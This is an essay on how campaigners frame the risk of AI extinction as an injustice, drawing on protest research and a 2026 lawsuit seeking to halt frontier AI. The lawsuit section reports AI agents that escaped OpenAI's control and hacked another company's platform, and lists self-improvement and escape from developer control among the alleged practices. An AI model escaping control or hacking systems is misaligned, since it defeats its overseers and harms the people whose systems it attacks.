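Today's children can't give informed consent, and a parent's consent stretches only so far. A parent may put a child in a car to get her to school, but can hardly sign away her safety for a stranger's profit. Children also have more years to lose than their grandparents do, and more years in which to meet the danger. Oberdiek cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that a child has a right to an open future, meaning that adults must not close off choices she will want to make later. Extinction would close off all of them. (Both the young and the old have brought climate suits, so age can support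 a claim in either direction.)

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit described a puzzle about people who are not yet born, which he called the non-identity problem. Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, and would not exist if their parents had conceived at a different time. Any large change in how people live alters who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive will be entirely different from those who would otherwise have existed.

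Suppose AI systems take permanent control in 2040, and people in 2200 live confined but bearable lives. Without those systems, their ancestors would have worked in other jobs and married other partners, so none of these people would exist. On the standard test that Bowen uses, an event harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. People who would otherwise not exist can't say that AI left them worse off, so it seems that nobody in 2200 has been harmed, although most people feel that something has gone badly wrong.

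Extinction is different because it prevents future people from existing instead of changing which ones exist. No one would be alive in 2200 to have a complaint, and it is difficult to see how anyone could wrong a person who never exists. Otherwise couples who use contraception would be wronging the children they don't have. The loss of all future generations may be the worst thing about extinction, as Parfit believed, without being an injustice to those generations. Campaigners who care most about the distant future therefore can't easily fit that concern into an injustice frame.

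The puzzle doesn't cover everyone born from now on. A girl born in 2030 and killed by an AI-designed virus in 2035 would clearly be a victim, because she would have lost the rest of her life. The case for an injustice frame is strongest for people already alive, followed by people not yet born who will be alive when the catastrophe comes.

### "Gambling with our lives"

Campaigners can shorten the consent argument to the accusation that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". The phrase implies that the companies keep the winnings while staking the public's lives, and it works at almost any probability of catastrophe that a listener finds believable. It also fits complaints about AI that are unrelated to extinction, which may help keep a coalition together.

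However, a demand for consent can backfire if the public says yes. If a legislature voted to let the companies carry on, the companies could claim to have permission, and the risk would be as large as before. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, avoids this problem by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It is also unclear whose permission would be enough, since Americans could not consent on behalf of people in Kenya.

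Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests the consent argument on its own, for example by giving two groups the same extinction warning and adding "and nobody asked you" to one of them. Older research on risk offers indirect support. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Psychologists later attributed much of that gap to other features of imposed risks, such as their potential for catastrophe. An extinction warning already describes a catastrophe, so pointing out the lack of consent might add less than Starr's estimate suggests.

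### The lawsuit to halt frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to intervene before a catastrophe. Irreplaceable's education fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They also want to bar AI systems from independently researching more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

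The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five that the groups call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
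- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The groups also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, a wrong against the public's health and enjoyment. They cite past incidents and possible future harm, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

Suing under this law avoids some of the dispute over whether risk alone counts as harm. American courts disagree about whether people can sue over a risk that has not yet injured them, such as the risk from a product defect that has never shown itself. Scheuerman, in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that people exposed only to risk should not be compensated, because risk alone does not set back their interests. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend holding people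 liable for the risks they impose. The nonprofits are asking for an order instead of compensation, and the California statute lets courts block practices that a business has only proposed. An order makes more sense than compensation when the risk is extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

The statute requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. ABC News reports that the four nonprofits suing over the risk of human extinction say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a loss of this kind in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna, so the nonprofits' suit may depend on how they spent their staff's time.

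The groups build much of their case from the companies' own warnings, which they say are "not wrong". In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they quote Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, predicting in 2015 that AI would most likely "lead to the end of the world". They also cite Elon Musk on "civilization destruction" and Anthropic's Dario Amodei on a roughly 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Anthropic, they note, told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

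These warnings help show that the companies knew about the danger, which matters in judging whether they acted recklessly. They are weaker evidence that the danger is real. Altman's remark is more than a decade old, and Amodei's 25% does not refer only to extinction. A judge may also interpret a leader's warning as a reason to take care rather than an admission that the company is breaking the law.

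The suit cites other harms besides extinction. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), leads with bioweapons and cyberattacks. The complaint opens with AI agents that escaped from OpenAI in July and hacked another company's platform. The court can therefore consider damage that has already happened, though stopping a few kinds of hacking would need a much narrower order than a halt to new models.

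Florida is seeking a related order in a case whose victims are easier to identify. It sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, then asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reported in November that the request was still pending.

Lawyers urged caution in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* two months before the nonprofits filed. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled on the claims, according to Bot Mutiny. There appears to have been no ruling by early December either.

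## Who can be blamed for a catastrophe that has not happened?

A lawsuit has to name a defendant. The four nonprofits in San Francisco named five companies, and Florida named one. William Gamson thought anger similarly needs a target. Campaigners against AI catastrophe could blame the people who run the AI companies, the investors who fund them, the governments that let them carry on, competition between the companies, or the AI systems themselves.

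### Anger needs a target

Gamson explained the idea in a chapter of Johnston and Klandermans's *Social Movements and Culture* (1995). When it rains on a parade, people may think it very unfair, but they have nobody to be angry with. They react similarly when they blame their troubles on "the system", society or human nature, accepting what they think they can't change and making the best of it. If they can blame a person instead, even one who is merely greedy or indifferent, they get angry rather than accept their troubles.

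Gamson allowed that people could be culprits even if earlier decisions and wider forces constrained them, provided they had some part in causing the harm or keeping it going.

Gamson also saw a danger in choosing a concrete target. Abstract forces shape people's lives, so a campaign may pick the wrong target, and its anger may create new victims while leaving the cause untouched. News coverage makes this more likely because reporters tell stories about individuals, and audiences calm down once the person blamed has gone. An AI company could replace its chief executive and still have the same investors, rivals and research plans. Gamson advised campaigns to choose concrete targets who can also affect the wider forces.

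### What 5,495 protesters wrote

For a long time this was mostly theory. *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (Ketelaars, 2016) tested it by comparing what protest organisers said with what protesters said. Between 2009 and 2012, researchers handed out more than 20,000 postal surveys at 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and about 30% were returned. Sixteen of the demonstrations opposed austerity, and the rest concerned the environment, discrimination or democracy. Ketelaars analysed the answers of 5,495 people who had explained in their own words why they came, who or what was to blame, and what should be done.

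She and two colleagues split the organisers' official texts into 583 separate claims. Coders then looked for each claim in the protesters' answers, even if the wording differed. For example, a protester who wrote that first-past-the-post "is not a good system" counted as agreeing with organisers who called the voting system unfair. A claim's resonance rose with the number of protesters at a demonstration who made it.

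Protesters were more likely to mention claims about everyday life than distant or technical ones. "Students shouldn't have to pay more to study" counted as everyday, while "Education is the motor of a knowledge-based economy" did not. Ketelaars estimates that 13% of protesters mentioned an average everyday claim, compared with 7% for other claims, although her regression implies a smaller ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

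The differences were larger for blame. The last column of the table applies her three categories to AI.

| Who or what the organisers blamed | Examples from the protests | Protesters who agreed | AI equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific person, party or organisation | The minister of defence, the Tories, the current government | 35% | Sam Altman, Google DeepMind |
| A general group | Banks, world leaders | 22% | Big Tech, investors |
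| An abstract cause | Privatisation, the economic system | 13% | The AI race, technological progress |

Everyone surveyed was already at a protest, so these results can't show that a specific target leads people to protest. Many may have blamed the minister long before they saw a leaflet. Ketelaars suspects that claims that don't appeal to protesters won't appeal to anyone else either. That seems reasonable, but claims that appeal to protesters may still not appeal to people who stayed home. The survey also left out failed campaigns, because researchers only went to demonstrations where they expected at least 2,000 people, about twice the size of PauseAI's London rally in November 2026.

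The 35% may have another explanation. The specific targets of an austerity protest have often just made the decision people are protesting. Students may name a minister because the minister cut their grants, and a campaign can't get the same effect by naming someone as responsible for a future danger.

The same main organisers held two Dutch student protests eight months apart, against the same planned cuts. In Amsterdam they talked mostly about the economy and blamed the government and politics in general. In The Hague they talked more about students' own lives, and they also blamed the Christian Democrats and the state secretary Halbe Zijlstra. On average, a claim resonated with 12.5% of protesters in The Hague and 8.7% in Amsterdam. But claims about blame resonated with 24% in The Hague and 22% in Amsterdam, so naming Zijlstra seems to have added little. The protests also differed in that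 an election had taken place between them.

Organisers have limited control over what protesters claim. About half of what protesters wrote matched nothing in the official texts, and fewer people repeated each claim when a text contained more of them.

### Blame, anger and the sense of control

Some experimental evidence suggests that identifying a culprit makes people angrier. Small and Loewenstein (2005), in *The Devil You Know*, found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than equivalent unidentified ones, even when they learned nothing meaningful about the person. Participants' self-reported anger accounted for the difference. Later research is mixed. *Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment* cites four papers in which identification helped offenders and two in which it hurt them, with one paper on both lists. A campaign that puts an executive's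 face on its placards could therefore make people more lenient toward the executive.

People also blame others to feel in control. Rothschild, Landau and colleagues (2012), in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating*, gave questionnaires to 114 people on an American campus. Some read that environmental destruction came from "unknown sources" and rated their own control over things such as tornadoes and droughts. Others answered neutral questions about their personalities. The first group then blamed oil companies more and had a stronger desire to punish them, scoring 4.66 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.94 for the second group. A third group, who had first reviewed their own wasteful habits, scored 4.53, apparently because they felt guilty.

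A second experiment, with 61 students, measured blame of international corporations. Not knowing the cause increased blame, but this effect disappeared if students first wrote about something in their lives that they completely controlled. In a third experiment, 64 students read about climate change and then answered questions about either oil companies or the Amish. Among those who had read that its causes were unknown, students asked about oil companies, a plausible culprit, felt more in control of their lives than students asked about the Amish (4.81 against 4.11 out of 6).

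The experiments used small groups, and the second split 61 students six ways, so the results need repeating with far more people. "Scapegoat" is a loaded word, because oil companies do bear some responsibility for climate change. If the findings hold, a believable culprit may give people some of the sense of agency that Gamson thought a movement needs. The findings also suggest that people will be keen to blame somebody, rightly or wrongly, for a danger they can't explain, and even the people who build AI find it hard to explain.

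### Does outrage bring signatures?

Anger isn't much use to a campaign if people only share it with each other. *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media* (Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2025) examined 24,785 petitions on Change.org and nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to them. Software scored each post for moral outrage, language about taking action, words such as "we" and "us", and words about kindness and generosity. The researchers then averaged the scores for each petition.

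Petitions whose posts contained more outrage spread further but did not get more signatures. A one-standard-deviation increase in outrage was associated with about 7% more likes and 10% more reposts. The same increase in language about action was associated with about 12% more signatures, compared with 10% for "we" words and 16% for kind words, but none of these was associated with many more likes or reposts.

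Outrage seemed to help indirectly, because more outraged petitions spread further and petitions that spread further collected more signatures. But among petitions that had spread equally far, the more outraged ones had fewer signatures, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In Dolan's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* (2025), Stefan Leach suggested to PsyPost that this may be because condemning an injustice is so satisfying that people feel less need to do anything else about it. He also warned that the study can't establish cause, and he didn't want readers to conclude that outrage has no value.

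An earlier study examined 45,377 Change.org petitions instead of the posts. According to Florida International University, the quarter of petitions with the fewest signatures contained many more moral cues than the rest. Strong moral language may have put off people with different values.

Neither study covers marching, and Leach and colleagues note that research has repeatedly linked anger to taking part in offline protest. A campaign that wants both attention and signatures could name the wrong and then immediately say what "we" can do about it.

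### Five candidates

Company leaders are the obvious people to blame, because they make the decisions and stand to profit from them, and the public already distrusts them. They presumably don't want anyone to die, but people can be reckless without intending harm. A chief executive can truthfully say that investors and rivals limit what any one company can do, which reduces the blame but doesn't remove it.

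Investors have power too, since they could attach conditions to their money. But there are many of them, and anyone with a pension may be one, so "they" starts to include the people the campaign is asking to march.

Governments do best on Gamson's second test. A government can bind every company in its country by law, which no company can do to its rivals, and voters can remove politicians who refuse to pass such a law. Protesters are also used to blaming governments. In Ketelaars's study, only a handful of claims won over more than half of the protesters at a demonstration, and those claims often blamed a government or a party. But governments have mostly failed to act, and people tend to judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. No government can bind foreign companies on its own, either.

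Competitive pressure may be the best explanation of the danger, but it may also be the hardest cause to direct anger at. Two companies might both prefer to slow down, but each might fear that if it slows down alone, the other will build the dangerous system anyway and take the market. Both then carry on, though neither wanted this outcome, and protesters have no one in particular to target. But competition doesn't force a company to lobby against a rule that would slow its rivals equally, or to keep its safety tests secret. Campaigners can blame a company for choices like these, which it could have made differently on its own.

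The AI system itself might be the direct killer, and it makes a familiar villain. But the system that could kill everybody doesn't exist yet, so it can't have wronged anyone. Nobody can shame it or vote it out, and talking about what "the AI" might do draws attention away from the people deciding whether to build it. (The same problem of timing arises with a future terrorist who might use AI to make a virus.)

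That leaves companies and governments as the most defensible targets. Companies are creating the risk, and governments could stop them.

### The people who warn about what they are building

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They publicly acknowledged a danger that companies in their position usually deny. Oil companies denied the danger of climate change, for example, and in such cases campaigners spend years proving what the companies knew.

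But their warnings also make them harder to portray as villains, because someone who shares your fear can sound like an ally. An audience may conclude that responsible people are handling the problem.

AI companies usually defend themselves by saying that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it's better for careful people to get there first. If a reckless rival really would build the same system a year later, a careful company might reduce the danger by staying in the lead. But any company that thinks it is more careful than the others can make this argument. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI over similar worries. Each new company hoped to make the race safer but also added another competitor to it.

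How much the defence excuses a leader depends on what else they do. It is fairly good for a leader who pushes for a rule that would bind everybody, including their own company, and promises to stop if the others stop, but poor for one who warns of extinction on a podcast while the company's lobbyists oppose such a rule. Campaigners can check lobbying records rather than guess at anyone's motives.

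### Google DeepMind's broken promise

PauseAI avoided some of these problems in 2025. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies had signed voluntary commitments to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to be open about how they did so. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, then published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April.

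On 30 June, PauseAI staged a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside the company's London office, accusing it of breaking its commitments. About 60 people gathered there. In August, 60 British parliamentarians made the same accusation in an open letter organised by PauseAI. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked the model. It had earlier described the model's March release as experimental.

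Google could argue that it kept its commitments, since they let companies withhold sensitive commercial information in some circumstances and companies agree only to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". But the public could use the model weeks before they could read anything substantial about its safety, which is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise.

Unlike an extinction warning, the complaint named a specific organisation and a wrong that had already happened. A listener could accept it, and a politician could sign the letter, while thinking that AI will never kill anyone. Competition was also a weaker excuse than usual, because Google could have published a report on time without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

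Focusing on a broken promise meant demanding much less. A company could publish every report on the day of release and still go on to build something catastrophic. Complaints about broken promises also work only against companies that have made promises, so other companies might learn to promise less. A protest of 60 people doesn't show that such complaints draw crowds, but the support of 60 parliamentarians suggests that they can win over people with more influence.

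### The cost of having villains

Blame can spread to people who don't deserve it. The staff of an AI company include cleaners, accountants and researchers whose whole job is to find dangers, and few of them can decide what the company builds. The claim "Everyone who works there is a murderer" gives a crowd a concrete target, but it misdirects anger in the way that worried Gamson.

A campaign that calls AI company employees killers could also lose its best witnesses. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September 2026 followed a warning from a researcher at Anthropic, and another employee with something alarming to report may hesitate to help a campaign that accuses them. Hostility might equally push some staff to resign or speak out, and there is little evidence either way.

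Threats and violence are the most serious harm that blame can lead to. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of a threat it linked to a man who had been active in Stop AI, a protest group that has blocked the company's doors. Stop AI said he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. The group expelled him, alerted the police and disavowed his actions. PauseAI also requires its protests to be peaceful.

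In April 2026 a man from Texas allegedly threw an incendiary device at Sam Altman's house. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that police found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI chief executives and investors. Prosecutors charged the man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Five days after the attack, another man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of the company's top executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and there was no violence or arrest. The same month, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children. San Francisco police have responded to several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

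These cases don't show that injustice frames cause violence. Millions of people have heard that AI companies are endangering them, and very few have threatened anyone. The motives also vary. The job applicant described his threat as punishment for an alleged theft, a complaint about something that had already happened.

The companies' own language may contribute. Combs's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026) quotes experts who argue that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Gamson expected people to resign themselves to things they can't change, and most probably do. But a few may decide that ordinary politics is useless. A campaign therefore has both a practical reason and a safety reason to offer lawful action that might work.

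Peaceful campaigners can face consequences for violence they had no part in. In *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (September 2026), Krištopaitytė reported on the company's plans to monitor its opponents. A company whose staff have received death threats has good reason to watch for more, but a system that tracks activists in general could include people who only want to protest peacefully.

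Attacking an executive is wrong whatever the size of the risk, and it would not reduce the risk. The company would appoint a successor, its rivals would carry on, and politicians would find it easier to dismiss everyone who had raised the alarm. Campaigners also have little to gain from making the blame personal. Ketelaars counted organisations as well as people as specific targets, and the Hague protesters barely responded when Zijlstra's name was added. "Google broke its promise" is already specific, and it makes clear what Google should do next.

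## Who acts, and who is "we", when everyone is at risk?

Naming a culprit gives people someone to be angry with, but Gamson's other two elements, agency and identity, are harder to supply when the threat is extinction. A danger that could kill everybody may seem too big to stop, and a "we" that includes everybody leaves nobody to oppose.

### Four motives for taking part

Benford studied how American campaigners for nuclear disarmament persuaded recruits, and each other, to take part. He found that they appealed to four motives.

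| Motive | Meaning | An AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The danger is grave | "AI could kill everyone alive" |
| Urgency | There is little time left | "It could happen within ten years" |
| Efficacy | Action can work | "If enough of us turn up, Parliament will have to listen" |
| Propriety | Taking part is a duty | "We owe it to our children to try" |

These motives sometimes worked against each other. Benford and Snow report that activists who stressed how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was became less confident that they could do anything about it. Someone who has just explained that missiles could destroy the city tonight may find it hard to believe that a petition will help. The activists got around this problem by talking more about duty, since a duty to try still holds even when success looks unlikely.

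Benford's finding is about the morale of the activists themselves, and it comes from a single movement. A survey from the following decade partly supports it. McKenzie-Mohr (1992), in *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior*, asked 140 adults about the nuclear arms race and another 140 about the environment. Activists on both issues differed from inactive people in how much threat they perceived, how well they thought particular tactics worked and how morally responsible they felt. Their sense of collective control, roughly the belief that people together can determine the outcome, did not set them apart. So a recruit may not need to believe that the movement will win, as long as this letter or that march seems worth the trouble. (The survey can't show whether such beliefs lead to activism or activism leads to the beliefs.)

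*What Makes Jackie Protest?*, which draws on interviews with 30 long-term religious activists, also found that duty motivated them more than expected results did. But people who care mainly about results probably quit after enough defeats, so many of those who stay will be people who act from duty. Duty may not draw in newcomers, even if it keeps long-term activists involved.

### Fear works better with something to do

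Nuclear campaigners at the time argued about the use of fear. *Scared stiff* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticised the "bombing run", a talk that described what a bomb would do to the listeners' own city. According to the article, such tactics had numbed many people, and activists should appeal to anger, love and hope and give people something to do.

Psychologists have tested frightening messages mostly on health topics. In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets had more effect on attitudes, but they did not get more students to the health centre. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and were asked to plan a time to go. About 28% of them went for an injection, compared with about 3% of the rest.

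Fifty years later, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on fear appeals, covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a modest positive effect on average, and a larger one when they also told people they could do something effective about the threat. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which counts against the claim about numbing. But these results may not carry over to AI, because a student can deal with the risk of tetanus alone in an afternoon, and no one can protect themselves from human extinction that way.

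### "Somebody will build it anyway"

Someone who believes that advanced AI is inevitable can fully accept an extinction warning and still reasonably see no point in acting. Campaigners often respond by denying that advanced AI is inevitable. *No AI money in politics*, an Action Network sign-up form for a campaign against the industry's political spending, describes a world in which AI replaces workers, artists and relationships, and says that this world "is not inevitable".

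A demand whose workings listeners can follow is a better answer than a denial, which doesn't tell people how to act. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group wants a global pause under an international AI Safety Agency. It thinks governments could enforce a pause because the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised. Listeners may still doubt that governments would agree to this, but they can at least see how governments could stop a company that ignored the pause.

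Testing before release is easier to believe in than a worldwide pause, because a single government can require it, while a pause needs every country with a leading AI company and a way to catch cheats. In May 2026, more than 60 Trump loyalists signed a letter from Humans First, a conservative campaign group, asking Trump to have the most powerful new models examined and approved before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). But testing would prevent less than a pause, because a test can miss a danger and a company could pass several tests on its way to a system that nobody can control.

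Campaigners can also break a distant demand into steps. Humans in Control, a cross-party American group, ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Its volunteers start by giving talks in their own towns. Later they will question candidates in the presidential primaries, hoping that the winner in 2028 will act in early 2029. An ordinary person could imagine doing either. But someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years may not want to wait until 2029 for the first big result. The group concedes that grassroots pressure alone won't produce an agreement, and it doesn't yet know whether its volunteers will stay.

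To explain what difference one more person makes, PauseAI tells a story about a member of the European Parliament who told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. If many politicians are in her position, then the cause lacks public support, and each extra protester adds a little.

Growth can support the same case. PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months. About 60 people came to its mock trial of Google DeepMind in June 2025. At that rate, a little over 300 would have come to its London rally in November 2026. Around 1,000 came, although news of AI agents hacking companies surely increased turnout.

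### Do robots make people feel more human?

Everyone would benefit from preventing extinction, including people who did nothing to prevent it. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each person does best by leaving others to protest. Polletta and Jasper (2001), in *Collective Identity and Social Movements*, explain that sociologists turned to identity partly to understand why people protest anyway. They define a collective identity as a person's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a broader community, category, practice or institution. It includes warm feelings towards the other members, so people may turn up because they enjoy each other's company or don't want to let each other down.

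Few people have much occasion to feel connected to all of humanity. Machines might change that by giving humans something to contrast themselves with. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested this idea in six studies with about 3,000 people.

Two of the studies measured how strongly people identify with humanity. In one, 583 people each wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce, a time they felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted themselves and 12 groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and right-wing extremists, into two boxes. On average, those who had written about robots put one more group in their own box than the others did.

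In the other study, 607 people chose from six pairs of circles labelled "You" and "Humanity", with different amounts of overlap, the pair that fitted them best. Some had first read that robots might soon be marrying people, taking their jobs and running for office. On average, this group chose a pair about two-thirds of a step closer together than the others did. The effect was similar among White, Black and Hispanic Americans.

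The second of these studies in effect replicated the first with a better-tested measure, but the same team ran both. Its wording may also have revealed the expected result to participants. The text about robots included a prompt to consider how they might feel "about other humans" in a world with more robots, and the comparison text did not. A replication by another laboratory, without that prompt, would be much more convincing.

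The team was mainly interested in prejudice, and found that thinking about robots reduced it by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. In one study, people played the treasurer of a future community and handed out bonuses averaging $100. They gave Black workers $4.67 less than White workers, but only $1.29 less when the community also included robots.

Other evidence points the opposite way. The essay study found no overall effect on prejudice. Jackson and colleagues also found, in data from 37 countries, that explicit prejudice had increased more in the countries that automated fastest, partly because of unemployment. Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* likewise describes automation straining relations between native-born workers and immigrants. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may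 unite against robots they see as a rival group, such as humanoids in a factory, but compete with one another when automation looks like an economic change, such as a self-checkout.

No one in these studies was asked to join a campaign. Even if the effect is real, it is awkward to use, because the "they" that might unite humanity is the machine, while the people most open to blame are other humans, namely company leaders and politicians. Setting humans against machines lets those people escape blame, but a campaign that blames them can no longer include all of humanity in its "we".

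### "We the people" against the billionaires

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, has tried to build the broadest "we". In March 2026 it launched *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles that a coalition had drafted in workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The declaration includes the conditional ban on superintelligence that the institute had called for in 2025. The coalition also wants off-switches for powerful systems, safety tests for chatbots, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

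The declaration's supporters disagree about much else. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both endorsed the declaration. Hundreds of organisations have signed, though they range from a national teachers' union to a sports photography website.

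The principles poll well too. Hardin reports that 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". But the survey asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements, according to Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and siding with humanity in a questionnaire requires no sacrifice.

Public sign-ups are a slightly harder test. The campaign group Ekō is collecting signatures for the declaration through *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) and wants a million. In November it was still asking people on its *Pro Human Declaration* page to help reach that number, and there appears to be no public count.

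Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) supplies the missing "they" by setting "we the people" against billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whom Ekō accuses of using the whole world as a laboratory. Polletta and Jasper cite historical research showing that the labels "worker" and "working class" have produced more combative labour movements, while "citizen" and "the people" have encouraged alliances between classes. Ekō seems to want the breadth of "the people" with some of the combativeness of "worker".

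Ekō has also tried other wordings. Its *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) compares AI with nuclear plants and aeroplanes, which have shutdown protocols and manual overrides, before turning to the billionaires. If Ekō published the share of visitors who signed each version, campaigners would learn something about which "we" persuades more people to sign.

### Why left and right couldn't share a group

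Humans First tried to turn cross-party agreement into an organisation. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, set it up in January 2026 with a start-up loan from CAIS, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It went public in March with a left wing and a right wing. That month dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall, where an associate of Bannon's represented Trump's supporters and one of the organisers came from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement.

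A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives". Its new chair was Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right use different words and work in completely different ways. She also said that her followers needed to trust her and that official ties to the other side would make that harder.

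The two sides worried about AI almost equally. Transformer cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about it. Both sides also blamed the tech industry, but for opposite reasons. Kremer attacked the Big Tech billionaires who had "deplatformed President Trump". The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes a boycott called QuitGPT, which urged people to drop ChatGPT because of donations to Trump.

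Arguments about who belonged continued after the choice of a party. In July, *The hidden left-wing network powering a ‘conservative’ rebellion* (Schmad, 2026) reported that Humans First had enlisted Green Party figures and Democratic-aligned activists for its protests. Other critics called Humans First "astroturf", a fake grassroots campaign, because a foundation with roots in effective altruism had given CAIS more than $10 million. (The same foundation is Transformer's main funder.) Kremer replied that she was not for sale.

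By October the group had an "America First AI Policy", described in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). The platform suits a national "we", which may well recruit American conservatives better than one that includes all of humanity. Public First Action, another group that wants AI safeguards, evidently thinks so, since in July it announced a $15 million project aimed at conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). But a worldwide pause would need Chinese and American citizens to see themselves as on the same side, at least on this issue.

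Pull The Plug, the British group behind the London march on 5 December, tries to include everyone through its main demand, which is for citizens' assemblies. In these, ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, would help decide how to govern AI. The demand treats people as citizens, whatever their party, and answers the complaint that nobody asked them. The Contentious Politics of AI Network described a London protest in February, soon after Pull The Plug launched, as the biggest anti-AI protest ever. But the invitation to the December march named particular groups who suffer from AI, so Pull The Plug seems to doubt that appealing to people as citizens is enough to draw a crowd.

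### Humans, or parents, workers and neighbours?

The mixed group that Kremer thought unworkable came together easily in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Just over 30 people protested there in July against a planned data centre, under the Humans First banner. They included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Renee Spaziani, a resident who helped organise the protest, learned only that day who Kremer was. The protesters Transformer met had come to stop a data centre in their own area and knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

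Even campaigns with "human" in their names tend to appeal to people in narrower roles, such as parents or students. The Future of Life Institute is spending up to $8 million on advertising under the slogan "Protect What's Human". The speaker in the institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign* (2026) is Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and she talks about families and "our kids". Humans in Control is looking especially for students, parents and people in small cities and rural areas.

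These roles have a practical advantage because their members often know each other already. Polletta and Jasper describe research that traces movement identities to people's shared positions in social networks, and to places where they can meet away from those in power, such as black churches before the civil rights movement. Nurses can meet on their wards, through their union and on picket lines, while humanity as a whole has no regular meeting place. The Contentious Politics of AI Network reports that 15,000 New York nurses went on strike in early 2026 and won AI safeguards in their contracts. The strike was about 15 times the size of PauseAI's November rally, though AI was only one of the issues behind it.

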